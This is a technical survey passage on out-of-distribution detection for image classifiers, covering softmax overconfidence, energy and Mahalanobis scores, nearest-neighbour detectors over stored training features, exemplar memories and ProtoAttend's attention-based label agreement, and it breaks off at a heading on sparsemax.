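# Out-of-distribution detection by comparing an input with stored training examples through learned attention

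## Background: spotting inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from a machine-learning model's training data. It matters most for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A network trained to distinguish ten kinds of animal and vehicle will also assign a photograph of a house number to one of those ten classes, because it has no "none of these" option. A detector runs beside the classifier and flags such inputs so that a person or another system can deal with them.

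One family of detectors stores training examples and uses attention, the core operation of modern language models, to compute how strongly a new input resembles each of them. If the input resembles none of the stored examples, it is probably unfamiliar. However, attention converts the resemblances into weights that add up to one, even for an input that resembles nothing stored. The detector's performance therefore depends heavily on whether it scores an input by how concentrated the weights are, whether the heavily weighted examples have the same label, or how large the resemblances were before they were converted.

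### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) describes the problem using two probability distributions. Inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs drawn from the other are out-of-distribution (OOD). Researchers can't specify the distribution of everything a deployed classifier might receive, so they simulate it, usually with a dataset that shares no classes with the training set. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces both the name and the practice to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016).

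Some unfamiliar inputs are much harder to detect than others. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022) uses near OOD images from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which are the same sort of photograph but show other things. Its far OOD images, which include handwritten digits and close-ups of textures, differ in style as well as content. The division is less principled for ImageNet, a much larger and more varied photograph collection. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that the near and far groups for ImageNet reflect how hard detection proved to be, so a weak near OOD result there is partly due to how the groups were defined.

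The style of inputs can also change while their classes stay the same. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) illustrates this with photographs and drawings of dogs. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) counts such inputs as ID, so an ideal detector would accept them, but not every experiment follows this rule.

### Why a classifier is confident about things it has never seen

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into positive numbers that sum to one:

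p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The largest softmax probability is the classifier's confidence. Because the exponential grows quickly, a modest lead in the logits becomes a near-certainty. Logits of 5, 1 and 1 give the first class a probability of 96%, as do logits of 1, −3 and −3, because only the differences between logits matter. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%.

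Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this overconfidence is a general property of ReLU networks. These networks, which replace negative intermediate values by zero, divide the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. Multiplying almost any input by an ever larger factor eventually moves it into a region it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. From then on each logit changes at a steady rate, so the logit with the highest rate pulls further ahead of the others and the confidence tends to 100%, even if all logits are divided by a constant. The proof assumes only that no two classes have the same linear part in that region.

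Pixels have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but image classifiers can still be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues found that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and 76% on CIFAR-100. They also scaled up noise images until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of about 8, and then forced the pixels back into the valid range. Its confidence was still above 95% on nearly all of those images.

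The same paper contains a counterexample that matters a good deal for detectors with a memory. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from distances to the training inputs x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Far from every training input, all the exponentials approach zero, so the logits do too, and the softmax gives each of the K classes a probability close to 1/K. Comparing inputs with training examples thus prevents the high confidence that ordinary networks can have far from the data. Later work modified ordinary networks to prevent it too. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) changes the classifier so that its predictions are provably close to uniform far from the data, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that dominates there.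 Guarantees about distant inputs help little with near OOD inputs, which are close to the training data.

### Scores, thresholds and how to grade them

A detector gives each input x a score S(x), which is higher for more familiar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022), the detector accepts x as in-distribution (ID) if S(x) ≥ λ and flags it as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. The threshold λ can be set without OOD data, often by choosing the value that accepts 95% of ID inputs. Accepted inputs go to the classifier as usual.

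Accuracy is a poor measure of an OOD detector because a detector that accepts every input scores high when OOD inputs are rare. Researchers mostly report two other metrics.

The first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Suppose three ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two OOD inputs score 0.6 and 0.3. The ID input scores higher in five of the six possible ID–OOD pairs, all except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

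An AUROC well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate known inputs as more unfamiliar than unknown ones. The cause may be an error in the data, so it is worth checking that first. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.326 on a document benchmark where the model had been trained on the supposedly unknown class, and the detector's reference set included that class's training documents. When the class was properly held out, the AUROC was 0.911. The same mistake can affect a detector that compares inputs with stored training examples.

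The second number, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. (ID counts as "positive" here, so accepting an OOD input is a false positive.) The lowest-scoring ID inputs determine this threshold, so a change in their scores can change FPR95 sharply. In the example above, the ID inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the OOD inputs score 0.6 and 0.3. With only three ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, which puts the threshold at 0.4. Only the OOD input at 0.6 passes, so FPR95 is 50%. If the lowest ID score were 0.2 instead, the threshold would drop to 0.2 and both OOD inputs would pass. FPR95 would rise to 100%, while the AUROC would fall only from 5/6 to 4/6.

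Real detectors show the same gap. Hein and colleagues used the confidence of their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to detect images of house numbers. The AUROC was a respectable 0.85, but the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepted 78% of the house numbers.

### Scores that need no stored examples

The simplest score is that confidence itself, the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It works better than the 91% on noise would suggest, because it only has to rank real digits above noise, and real digits usually get an even higher confidence. The AUROC for digits against that noise was 90%. The baseline works less well when the two sources are similar. For a grammatical tagger trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs, the AUROC was only 61%. The baseline can also fail on individual inputs. Valdenegro-Toro finds pictures of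 clothing that a digit classifier labels with very little uncertainty.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, replaced the softmax probability with the energy of the logits. At the usual setting the energy is E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(f_j), and a low value means familiar. The relation between the two scores is short enough to write out:

log max_k p_k = max_k f_k − log Σ_j exp(f_j)

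Softmax confidence measures how far the largest logit is above the rest, while energy also reflects how large the logits are. In one pair of images, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number had nearly equal confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. Using energy instead of softmax confidence lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on house numbers and textures. The scaling argument also applies to energy. If the largest logit keeps growing as an input is scaled up, the negative energy grows too, and the input is scored as increasingly familiar.

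Another approach uses the input to the network's last layer instead of the network's outputs. This input is a list of numbers called the feature vector, and the part of the network that computes it is the encoder. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, averaged the feature vectors of each class and scored an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. This distance accounts for how much each feature varies and how features vary together. With a CIFAR-10 network and a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, softmax confidence detected 32% of images of house numbers and Mahalanobis distance detected 55%. Adding a small, deliberate perturbation to each input and combining the scores of several layers raised that to 96%.

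The Mahalanobis score summarizes the training set as one mean per class and a shared covariance matrix, which assumes that the features of each class are normally distributed. Sun and colleagues tested such features statistically and found that they were not. Storing the training examples themselves avoids this assumption.

### Attention, with training examples as the keys

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, describe attention as an operation on a query and a set of key–value pairs, all of them vectors. The query stands for what to look up, each key for what a stored item offers for comparison, and each value for what that item contributes if it matches. The first step takes the dot product of the query with every key: multiply the matching components and add up the results. The outcome is a similarity score, large when the two vectors point the same way.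 A softmax then turns the scores into attention weights,

w_i = exp(β q·k_i) / Σ_j exp(β q·k_j),

and the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

The factor β is the inverse temperature. Suppose a query has similarity scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 with three keys. At β = 1 the weights are 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21, so no key dominates. At β = 10 they are 0.98, 0.02 and nearly 0. Vaswani and colleagues set β to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions in each vector, because dot products tend to grow with d and would otherwise make the softmax put so much weight on one key that training stalls.

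In a language model, the keys usually come from the same text as the query, and attention relates one word to the others. In the detectors considered here, the query comes from the new input, the keys are the feature vectors of stored training examples, and the values can be the labels of those examples. Arık and Pfister (2019) describe this as attention "at sample level" in *ProtoAttend*.

The change brings back the softmax problem, this time in the attention weights. If all three similarity scores in the example fall by 0.9, to 0, −0.4 and −0.8, the weights stay exactly the same, although the first query had a close match in the memory and the second has none. The RBF network avoided high confidence far from the data because its exponentials could all approach zero together. Attention divides the exponentials by their sum, so as the input moves away in almost any direction, the weight concentrates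 on a single stored example, for the same reason that confidence concentrated on one class in Hein and colleagues' theorem. Cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores length, prevents this growing concentration but does not restore the overall level of similarity lost in the division.

### From nearest neighbours to neural memories

Comparing an input with stored examples goes back to nearest-neighbour classification, which finds the k training examples closest to a new input and assigns the most common label among them. The method needs no training, but its accuracy depends on how closeness is measured, and distance between raw pixels is a poor measure.

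*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced a model that learns the similarity measure. It addresses few-shot learning, where a model must handle new classes from one or a handful of examples each. Encoders turn the new input x and the labelled examples x_i into feature vectors, and a softmax over their cosine similarities gives each example a weight a(x, x_i). The prediction is the weighted sum of the labels, ŷ = Σ_i a(x, x_i) y_i. With suitable choices of a, this formula becomes nearest-neighbour voting or a kernel density estimate. The model trains on the same kind of task it is tested on, so each training step draws a few classes, shows a few examples of each and asks for the labels of others. Given one drawing each of five unfamiliar handwritten characters, matching networks classified further drawings with 98.1% accuracy, against 80.0%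 for nearest neighbours on the features of an ordinary classifier. However, they do not reject unfamiliar inputs. The weights for a drawing of a sixth character still sum to one, and the drawing receives one of the five labels.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, used stored training examples to test whether the training data support a prediction. At every layer of a trained network, their method finds the 75 training examples whose internal representations are closest to that of the new input. For each candidate label, it counts the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. It makes the same count for several hundred held-out examples, using their known labels. The candidate's support is the share of held-out examples whose counts are at least as high as its own. The method predicts the label with the most support, and that support is the prediction's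 credibility.

When a digit classifier was shown typeface letters, mean credibility was 6% and mean softmax confidence was 33%. For a house-number classifier shown CIFAR-10 images, the figures were 15% and 52%. For digits rotated by 45 degrees, which Papernot and McDaniel counted as OOD although their classes had not changed, they were 9% and 31%. These averages are not detection rates. Credibility for genuine house numbers spread over the whole range, so a threshold strict enough to reject the CIFAR-10 images would also reject some house numbers. An attacker could also fool the method by altering an image until its first-layer representation matched that of another class. This worked on 70% of house numbers, though many of the altered images had become ambiguous to people too.

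Deep k-nearest neighbours uses distance only to choose the neighbours. If an input lies far from everything in the memory, but its 75 closest examples at every layer share a label, its credibility is as high as that of a clear example of the class.

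## Choosing the features and filling the memory

Unlike deep k-nearest neighbours, the detector by Sun and colleagues ignores the neighbours' labels and scores an input only by its distance from the stored training examples. It has no attention weights and needs no training beyond the classifier's own, which makes it the simplest working detector with a memory. Its results depend heavily on which encoder produces the features and which examples go into the memory, and every detector with a memory requires these two choices.

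### The nearest-neighbour detector

The memory stores the feature vector that the encoder produces for each training image (the penultimate features). For ResNet-18, a widely used small image network, this vector has 512 numbers. Each vector is divided by its length before it is stored, so that its length becomes 1.

A new input goes through the same two steps, which give the query z. The detector computes the Euclidean distance from z to each stored vector z_i, sorts the distances and takes the k-th smallest, r_k(z). The score is S(x) = −r_k(z), so an input counts as familiar if at least k stored examples are close to it. For vectors of length 1,

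‖z − z_i‖² = 2 − 2 z·z_i

so distance and cosine similarity carry the same information. A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a distance of 0.45, and a similarity of 0.5 to a distance of 1. The score therefore depends only on the k-th largest similarity score in the memory, before any softmax.

Using the k-th neighbour instead of the nearest prevents one mislabelled or unusual training image from making a strange input look familiar. However, a rare kind of ID input looks unfamiliar if the memory contains fewer than k similar examples.

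*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes setting the threshold from ID data alone by computing the distance from each of the n reference examples to its k-th nearest neighbour, sorting these distances in ascending order, and taking the one at position n(1 − α). α is the share of familiar inputs that the user is willing to reject. With 1,000 reference examples and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th distance. Encoders usually fit their training images more closely than new ones, so held-out ID images give a more realistic threshold.

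### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues stored all 50,000 training images and set k to 50. They trained the ResNet-18 with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct class. The OOD images came from five datasets, one of house numbers, one of textures and three of scenes (LSUN, iSUN and Places365). Their method had an average FPR95 of 29.15%, compared with 37.94% for Mahalanobis distance on the same network, 38.02% for energy and 57.67% for softmax confidence.

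The nearest-neighbour detector had the lower average FPR95 because Mahalanobis distance did much worse on two of the five datasets. Mahalanobis distance accepted 68% of LSUN and 84% of Places365, while the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 19% and 48%. Mahalanobis distance had the lower FPR95 on the other three datasets, including house numbers, where it accepted 9% of the images and the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 28%.

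Both methods improved greatly when the encoder was trained contrastively, to pull the feature vectors of same-class images together and push those of different classes apart. Average FPR95 fell to 11.07% for nearest neighbours and to 16.52% for SSD+, which applies Mahalanobis distance to contrastive features. The features alone don't explain such a low FPR95, because five older outlier detectors averaged 37% or more on the same features. Near OOD inputs remained hard to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 39% of the images and SSD+ accepted 46%.

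ImageNet is a harder test, with 1,000 classes and well over a million training images. Using a larger network, ResNet-50, with 2,048 features per image and k = 1,000, the nearest-neighbour detector had an average FPR95 of 38.5% on contrastive features, against 63.2% for SSD+. Its advantage was much less clear on cross-entropy features. Its average FPR95 was lower than that of energy (54.7% against 58.4%), but energy had the higher AUROC (86.2% against 84.4%) and the lower FPR95 on three of the four OOD datasets. The nearest-neighbour detector had the lower average only because of the textures dataset, where it accepted 11% of the images and energy accepted 54%.

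### Why every vector gets the same length

The detector fails unless the vectors are scaled to length 1. On ImageNet with contrastive features, skipping this step raised FPR95 by 61 percentage points, so the detector accepted almost every OOD image.

In that network, ID images tended to have longer feature vectors than OOD images, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose an ID query and its k-th neighbour both have length 10 and their cosine similarity is 0.4. The distance between them is √(100 + 100 − 80), or about 11. Now suppose an OOD query has length 2 and its cosine similarity to a stored vector of length 10 is only 0.1. The distance between them is √(100 + 4 − 4) = 10, so the OOD query is closer to its stored vector than the ID query is, even though its direction is less similar.

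In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the same scaling also improves detection with Mahalanobis distance, consistently lowering the false-positive rate across the 44 ImageNet models they tested. The method assumes normally distributed features, but the lengths of the feature vectors varied far more than that assumption allows, both between and within classes. In one model, images with short feature vectors scored as familiar whether they were ID or OOD. Plain black or single-colour images often produce small activations, which explains why the unscaled detector tends to miss them. In some networks, ID vectors are not longer than OOD vectors, so length alone is an unreliable signal.

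With scaled features, Mahalanobis distance outperformed the detectors based on cosine similarity, including nearest-neighbour search on scaled features. This weakens one of Sun and colleagues' comparisons. Mahalanobis distance conventionally uses unscaled features, so part of its deficit on the cross-entropy network probably came from the lack of scaling rather than from summarising each class by its mean. The comparison on contrastive features is fairer because SSD+ also scales its features, and the stored examples still performed better there.

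Unusually large values in individual features can also distort the distances. When Sun and colleagues clipped such values on ImageNet, the average FPR95 fell from 38.5% to 26.5%.

### The choice of k and the optimality theorem

Sun and colleagues tried values of k from 1 to 5,000 and used validation to choose one for each dataset: 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours worked about as well as using only the distance to the k-th. Later papers do not all use these values. *MahaVar* (2026) runs the same detector with k = 3 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1 for CIFAR-100, and searches only a sample of the training set.

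The size of the memory explains some of this variation. The distance to the k-th neighbour gives an estimate of how densely ID examples are packed around the query. For n stored vectors of length 1 with m components each, the estimated density is

p̂_in(z) = k / (c · n · r_k(z)^(m−1))

where c is a constant. Only the ratio k/n enters the formula, so k should shrink along with the memory. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of ImageNet, the best k fell from 1,000 to 10.

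This estimate is also the basis of their optimality theorem. Suppose a share ε of incoming inputs is OOD. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that an input with features z is ID:

p(ID | z) = (1 − ε) p_in(z) / [(1 − ε) p_in(z) + ε p_out(z)]

The best possible detector accepts inputs for which this probability is high enough. The theorem assumes that OOD features are equally likely everywhere outside the regions where ID features are dense and never occur inside them, so that the formula can be used without any OOD data. Under that assumption, the estimated probability falls as the distance r_k grows, so a suitable threshold on r_k gives the same decisions as a threshold on the estimated probability.

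The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it concerns the estimated density and not the true one. The error of the estimate shrinks at a rate governed by

(k/n)^(1/(m−1)) + √(1/k)

With 50,000 stored vectors, k = 50 and m = 512, the first term is (50/50,000)^(1/511), or about 0.99. Halving it at the same k would require 2^511 times as many examples. The detector works far better than you would expect from this rate, presumably because trained features vary in far fewer than 512 independent directions.

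The assumption that OOD features spread evenly is also optimistic. Near-OOD inputs cluster around the known classes, and an encoder that discards what is new about an input can place it inside a dense region.

### How the encoder's training shapes the distances

The contrastive loss that Sun and colleagues used is closely related to attention. Take an image i in a training batch, and let P be the set of other images in the batch with the same class. The loss for image i is

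−(1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} log [ exp(β z_i·z_p) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(β z_i·z_a) ]

The fraction is the attention weight that image i, as the query, gives to image p when the rest of the batch serves as the memory. Training therefore increases the attention weight on examples of the same class. The inverse temperature β was 10. The loss uses vectors from a small network added on top of the encoder, which reduces the features to 128 numbers. The detector omits this network and uses the penultimate features, because they gave better results on every OOD dataset.

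*How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022) introduced CIDER, a training method that also explicitly spreads the classes apart. With nearest-neighbour distance as the score, CIDER's FPR95 was 13 percentage points lower than ordinary contrastive training's.

However, training on distances does not always help. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) trained ResNet-18 with four losses, five times each per dataset. One of them, triplet loss, takes two images from one class and one from another, and requires the distance within the class to be smaller than the distance between classes by a fixed margin. They scored the triplet networks by distance to the nearest training example and the cross-entropy networks by the entropy of the softmax probabilities,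 which is high when the probabilities are spread over many classes.

| Training set | Loss | ID accuracy | Near OOD AUROC | Far OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 95.0% | 88.2% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Triplet | 93.6% | 88.9% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 77.1% | 80.9% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Triplet | 69.0% | 77.0% | 80.5% |
| ImageNet-200 | Cross-entropy | 86.7% | 83.5% | 91.2% |
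| ImageNet-200 | Triplet | 68.1% | 74.4% | 84.7% |

Triplet loss did slightly better with ten classes and much worse with 200. Genç and colleagues suggest that useful triplets become harder to find as the number of classes grows. The loss and the score changed together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Still, the triplet network misclassified almost a third of the ID images from ImageNet-200, so its distances separated even the known classes poorly.

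Another open question is how tightly each class should cluster. In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) tested CenterLoss, which penalises the squared distance between each feature vector and the centre of its class. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the average AUROC over three OOD datasets from 0.9483 to 0.9366, although it slightly improved classification. Ray concludes that tight clusters harm detection.

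The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Ray trained the version without the penalty only once. Five runs with the penalty ranged from 0.921 to 0.945, with a standard deviation of 0.0085, so a difference of 0.0117 could be partly chance. The detector also combined Mahalanobis distance, similarity to the class means and softmax entropy in a small network trained on sample outliers, instead of using nearest neighbours. Ray suggests that tight clusters distort the covariance matrix, which a nearest-neighbour detector does not use.

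*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025), by contrast, reports better detection with more collapsed features. Neural collapse is the tendency of a classifier's features, late in training, to gather tightly around evenly spaced class means. In one network, the detection error averaged over eight OOD datasets was 69% for a strongly collapsed layer and 91% for a less collapsed one. However, the less collapsed layer was better for learning to classify new datasets, with an error of 57% against 84%. Discarding the variation within a class may help to reject other classes but lose information that a different task needs.

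The benefit of collapse seems to depend on the score. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many detectors across networks and training methods, and found that their ranking was correlated with measures of neural collapse. Scores based on class prototypes or class boundaries did better on more collapsed features. The paper then used eight such measures, all computed from training data, to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors for a new network. Compared with any single fixed choice, the best detector on the shortlist cut the average shortfall from the best available detector by 55–80%. The practical gain is smaller, because someone still has to choose from the shortlist. The result supports choosing the encoder and the score together.

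The depth of the features also matters. Ray's detector had an average AUROC of 0.927 with features from the network's last stage alone, and 0.937 when it added features from an earlier stage, which responds more to texture and colour. Most of the gain was on house numbers, which look quite unlike the CIFAR-10 photographs. This comparison, too, is based on single runs.

### Every example, a sample, exemplars or class means

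After fixing the encoder, the designer chooses which vectors to keep. The smallest memory holds one mean per class, as in the Mahalanobis detector and in SHE, a detector based on Hopfield energy. A mean represents a class well if its examples form a single cluster. If features collapsed completely, all the examples of a class would have the same vector, and storing thousands of them would add no information beyond the mean.

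Means can mislead when a class has several clusters. Suppose half the examples of a class point in one direction and the other half point 60 degrees away. Their mean is 30 degrees from each group. An unfamiliar input that points the same way as the mean has a similarity of 1 to it, while every genuine example has a similarity of only 0.87. Comparing each input with its closest stored examples instead correctly ranks the genuine inputs higher, with a score of 1 against 0.87 for the unfamiliar one.

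Storing every example avoids this problem but is often unnecessary. On ImageNet with contrastive features, Sun and colleagues found that storing a random 1% of the training set gave an average FPR95 of 39.2%, compared with 38.5% for the full set. A random sample can still miss small groups of examples, and this matters more as the sample shrinks.

*A Mixture of Exemplars Approach for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection with Foundation Models* (Mannix and Bondell, 2023) presents MoLAR, which chooses its stored examples by clustering. MoLAR takes its features from DINOv2, a large image model trained without labels, and leaves that model unchanged while training a small network on top. It scales the feature vectors of all training images to length 1 and groups them by k-means clustering, which looks for a given number of centres that are as close as possible to the vectors around them. It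 then keeps the image nearest to each centre as an exemplar.

MoLAR classifies an input by attention over the exemplars, using the same formula as matching networks. Its OOD score is the distance to the nearest exemplar, which takes almost no extra computation because the classifier has already computed the similarities. Mannix and Bondell compared this with searching the whole training set.

| Training set | Stored images | Near OOD AUROC | Far OOD AUROC | Search time per image |
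|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 95.4% | 99.1% | 0.15 ms |
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 94.4% | 98.0% | 0.0002 ms |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.15 ms |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 95.5% | 97.1% | 0.001 ms |
| ImageNet-200 | 258,951 | 90.7% | 96.7% | 0.75 ms |
| ImageNet-200 | 600 | 91.4% | 96.7% | 0.002 ms |

A few hundred exemplars did about as well as the full set on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, and 40 exemplars lost about one point on CIFAR-10. The selection method made a clear difference in this smallest memory, where near-OOD AUROC was 94.4% with k-means and 89.6% with random selection.

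Such a small memory works partly because MoLAR trains its features around the exemplars. When Mannix and Bondell applied CIDER to the same DINOv2 features, its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.4% with the full memory to 90.7% with exemplars.

Much of the performance comes from DINOv2 itself. With the full CIFAR-10 memory, its features reached a near OOD AUROC of 95.8% without further training, slightly above MoLAR's 95.4%. On CIFAR-100 they reached 89.9%, which MoLAR raised to 94.9% and CIDER lowered to 76.5%. Contrastive training therefore does not reliably improve an encoder that is already good. A training collection this large may also contain the supposedly unknown images, and Mannix and Bondell note that DINOv2's included some of the OOD datasets.

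Clustering without labels can leave whole classes out of the memory. On Food-101, a dataset of photographs of 101 dishes, 202 exemplars covered every class in only a quarter of the runs. ID inputs from a missing class have no close match, so the detector is likely to flag them. If labels are available, clustering each class separately avoids the problem, and Mannix and Bondell recommend considering it when some classes are small or there are many classes.

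### Storage and search

A memory of 50,000 vectors with 512 numbers each takes up about 102 MB at the usual four bytes per number. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) stores its features at two bytes per number, which would halve this to 51 MB. At four bytes per number, a 1% sample takes up about 1 MB, 40 exemplars take up 82 kB and ten class means take up 20 kB. Mahalanobis distance requires a 512 × 512 covariance matrix as well as the class means. The matrix adds about 1 MB, so this method uses more memory than storing 40 exemplars.

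ImageNet requires roughly a hundred times more memory and computation. Storing 2,048 features for each of its 1.28 million training images takes about 10.5 GB, and comparing one query with all of them requires some 2.6 billion multiplications. Graphics processors do this quickly. Sun and colleagues measured 10.5 milliseconds per image for the network and an exact search through the full memory. With the 1% sample, the time fell to 7.0 milliseconds, about the same as for the energy score, which requires no search.

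The search can also cover only part of the memory. It can compare the query only with stored examples of the predicted class, which removes nine tenths of the comparisons in a balanced ten-class problem. It can also use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which libraries such as Faiss provide. This typically divides the stored vectors into groups in advance and searches only the groups closest to the query.

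Approximate search sometimes misses a true neighbour. If it computes the remaining distances exactly, it can overestimate the k-th smallest distance but never underestimate it, because the k-th smallest distance among some of the vectors can't be smaller than the k-th smallest among all of them. Missed neighbours therefore make inputs, including ID inputs, look more unfamiliar than they are. Setting the threshold with the same approximate search corrects for this on average, but an ID input whose neighbours are in a skipped group can still trigger a false alarm.

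## Learning attention weights over training examples

A nearest-neighbour detector compares an input with stored training examples by a fixed rule such as Euclidean distance, and the classifier does not use those examples when it makes a prediction. Arık and Pfister's ProtoAttend learns the comparison together with the classifier and bases its prediction on the stored examples that receive the most attention. The labels of those examples indicate how well the training data support the prediction. ProtoAttend is mainly meant to explain predictions by showing people the training examples behind them, and the paper includes only brief tests on OOD inputs.

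### The decision and the label-agreement score

The same encoder turns the new input and the stored training examples into feature vectors. Three separate fully connected layers, each followed by a ReLU, then compute a query, a key and a value from each vector. In the CIFAR-10 model, queries and keys have 16 dimensions and values have 128. The attention weights w_j follow the formula given earlier, with β = 1/√16, although another normalisation can replace softmax.

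Queries and keys come from separate layers, so training can adjust which features affect the comparison. Arık and Pfister describe nearest-neighbour search as the special case in which queries, keys and values are all the same vector and the training loss does not depend on the memory.

The prediction comes from a mixture of the input's own value v and the weighted sum of the stored values v_j:

ŷ(α) = g((1 − α) v + α Σ_j w_j v_j)

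Here g is a linear layer that produces the logits. At α = 0 the memory has no effect and the model is an ordinary classifier. At α = 1 the input affects the prediction only through the attention weights. Matching networks work similarly, but they sum labels instead of learned value vectors.

Label agreement is the share of attention weight on stored examples whose label y_j equals the predicted class ŷ:

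C = Σ_j w_j · 1[y_j = ŷ]

The term 1[…] equals one if the labels match and zero otherwise. If the model predicts "dog" and the weights are 0.5 on one dog, 0.3 on another dog and 0.2 on a cat, label agreement is 0.8.

Deep k-nearest neighbours, the earlier method that counts neighbours with conflicting labels, uses a similar idea. CleverHans' *How to know when machine learning does not know* (2019), a blog post about that method, explains that an input is ambiguous if its support comes from training examples of several classes. The post treats withholding predictions on such inputs as a form of OOD detection. But an input can be ambiguous without being unfamiliar, such as a garment halfway between a coat and a shirt when both classes are in the training set.

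### Why training needs the input and the memory

Each training step draws a batch of inputs and a new random set of training examples as the memory. It sums the classification losses at α = 0, 0.5 and 1, then updates the encoder and all the layers together. Arık and Pfister compared this combined loss with simpler losses on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing in ten classes.

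| Loss computed at | Accuracy from the input alone (α = 0) | Accuracy through the memory (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 94.28% | 13.13% |
| α = 1 | 10.92% | 94.21% |
| α = 0.5 | 94.01% | 94.25% |
| α = 0, 0.5 and 1 | 94.37% | 94.45% |

α = 0 is the only setting in which the attention weights don't enter the loss, so the query and key layers aren't trained. Accuracy through the memory is then 13.13%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Adding untrained attention to a finished classifier is therefore not enough.

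Training on α = 1 alone also fails. Predictions through the memory are accurate, but the model can reach them by attending to the wrong examples. For instance, it could attend to stored bags whenever the input is a coat, and the last layer could learn to map "mostly bags" to "coat". The prediction would be correct, but the retrieved labels would contradict it.

Including the input's own value prevents this. The same linear layer must then produce "coat" from both the coat's own value and the weighted sum of stored values, which is easiest if the heavily weighted examples are coats. The loss at α = 0.5 contains both parts and works almost as well alone as the sum of all three losses. Arık and Pfister chose the sum because the retrieved examples sometimes looked slightly better.

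Arık and Pfister also measured label agreement in the same experiment. For the chosen loss, they list an average of 0.928 for correct predictions and 0.047 for wrong ones. Each number is probably that group's contribution to the average over the whole test set, so the second is small mainly because few predictions are wrong, not because wrong predictions have almost no support in the memory. If so, dividing each number by its group's share of the test set gives an agreement of about 0.98 for correct predictions and 0.85 for wrong ones.

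The model trained on α = 0 alone supports this reading. Its listed values, 0.029 and 0.194, would make agreement much higher for wrong predictions than for correct ones. After the same division, both are about 0.22. Untrained attention should produce this result, because its label agreement carries no information about whether a prediction is correct.

### Softmax, sparsemax and the entropy penalty

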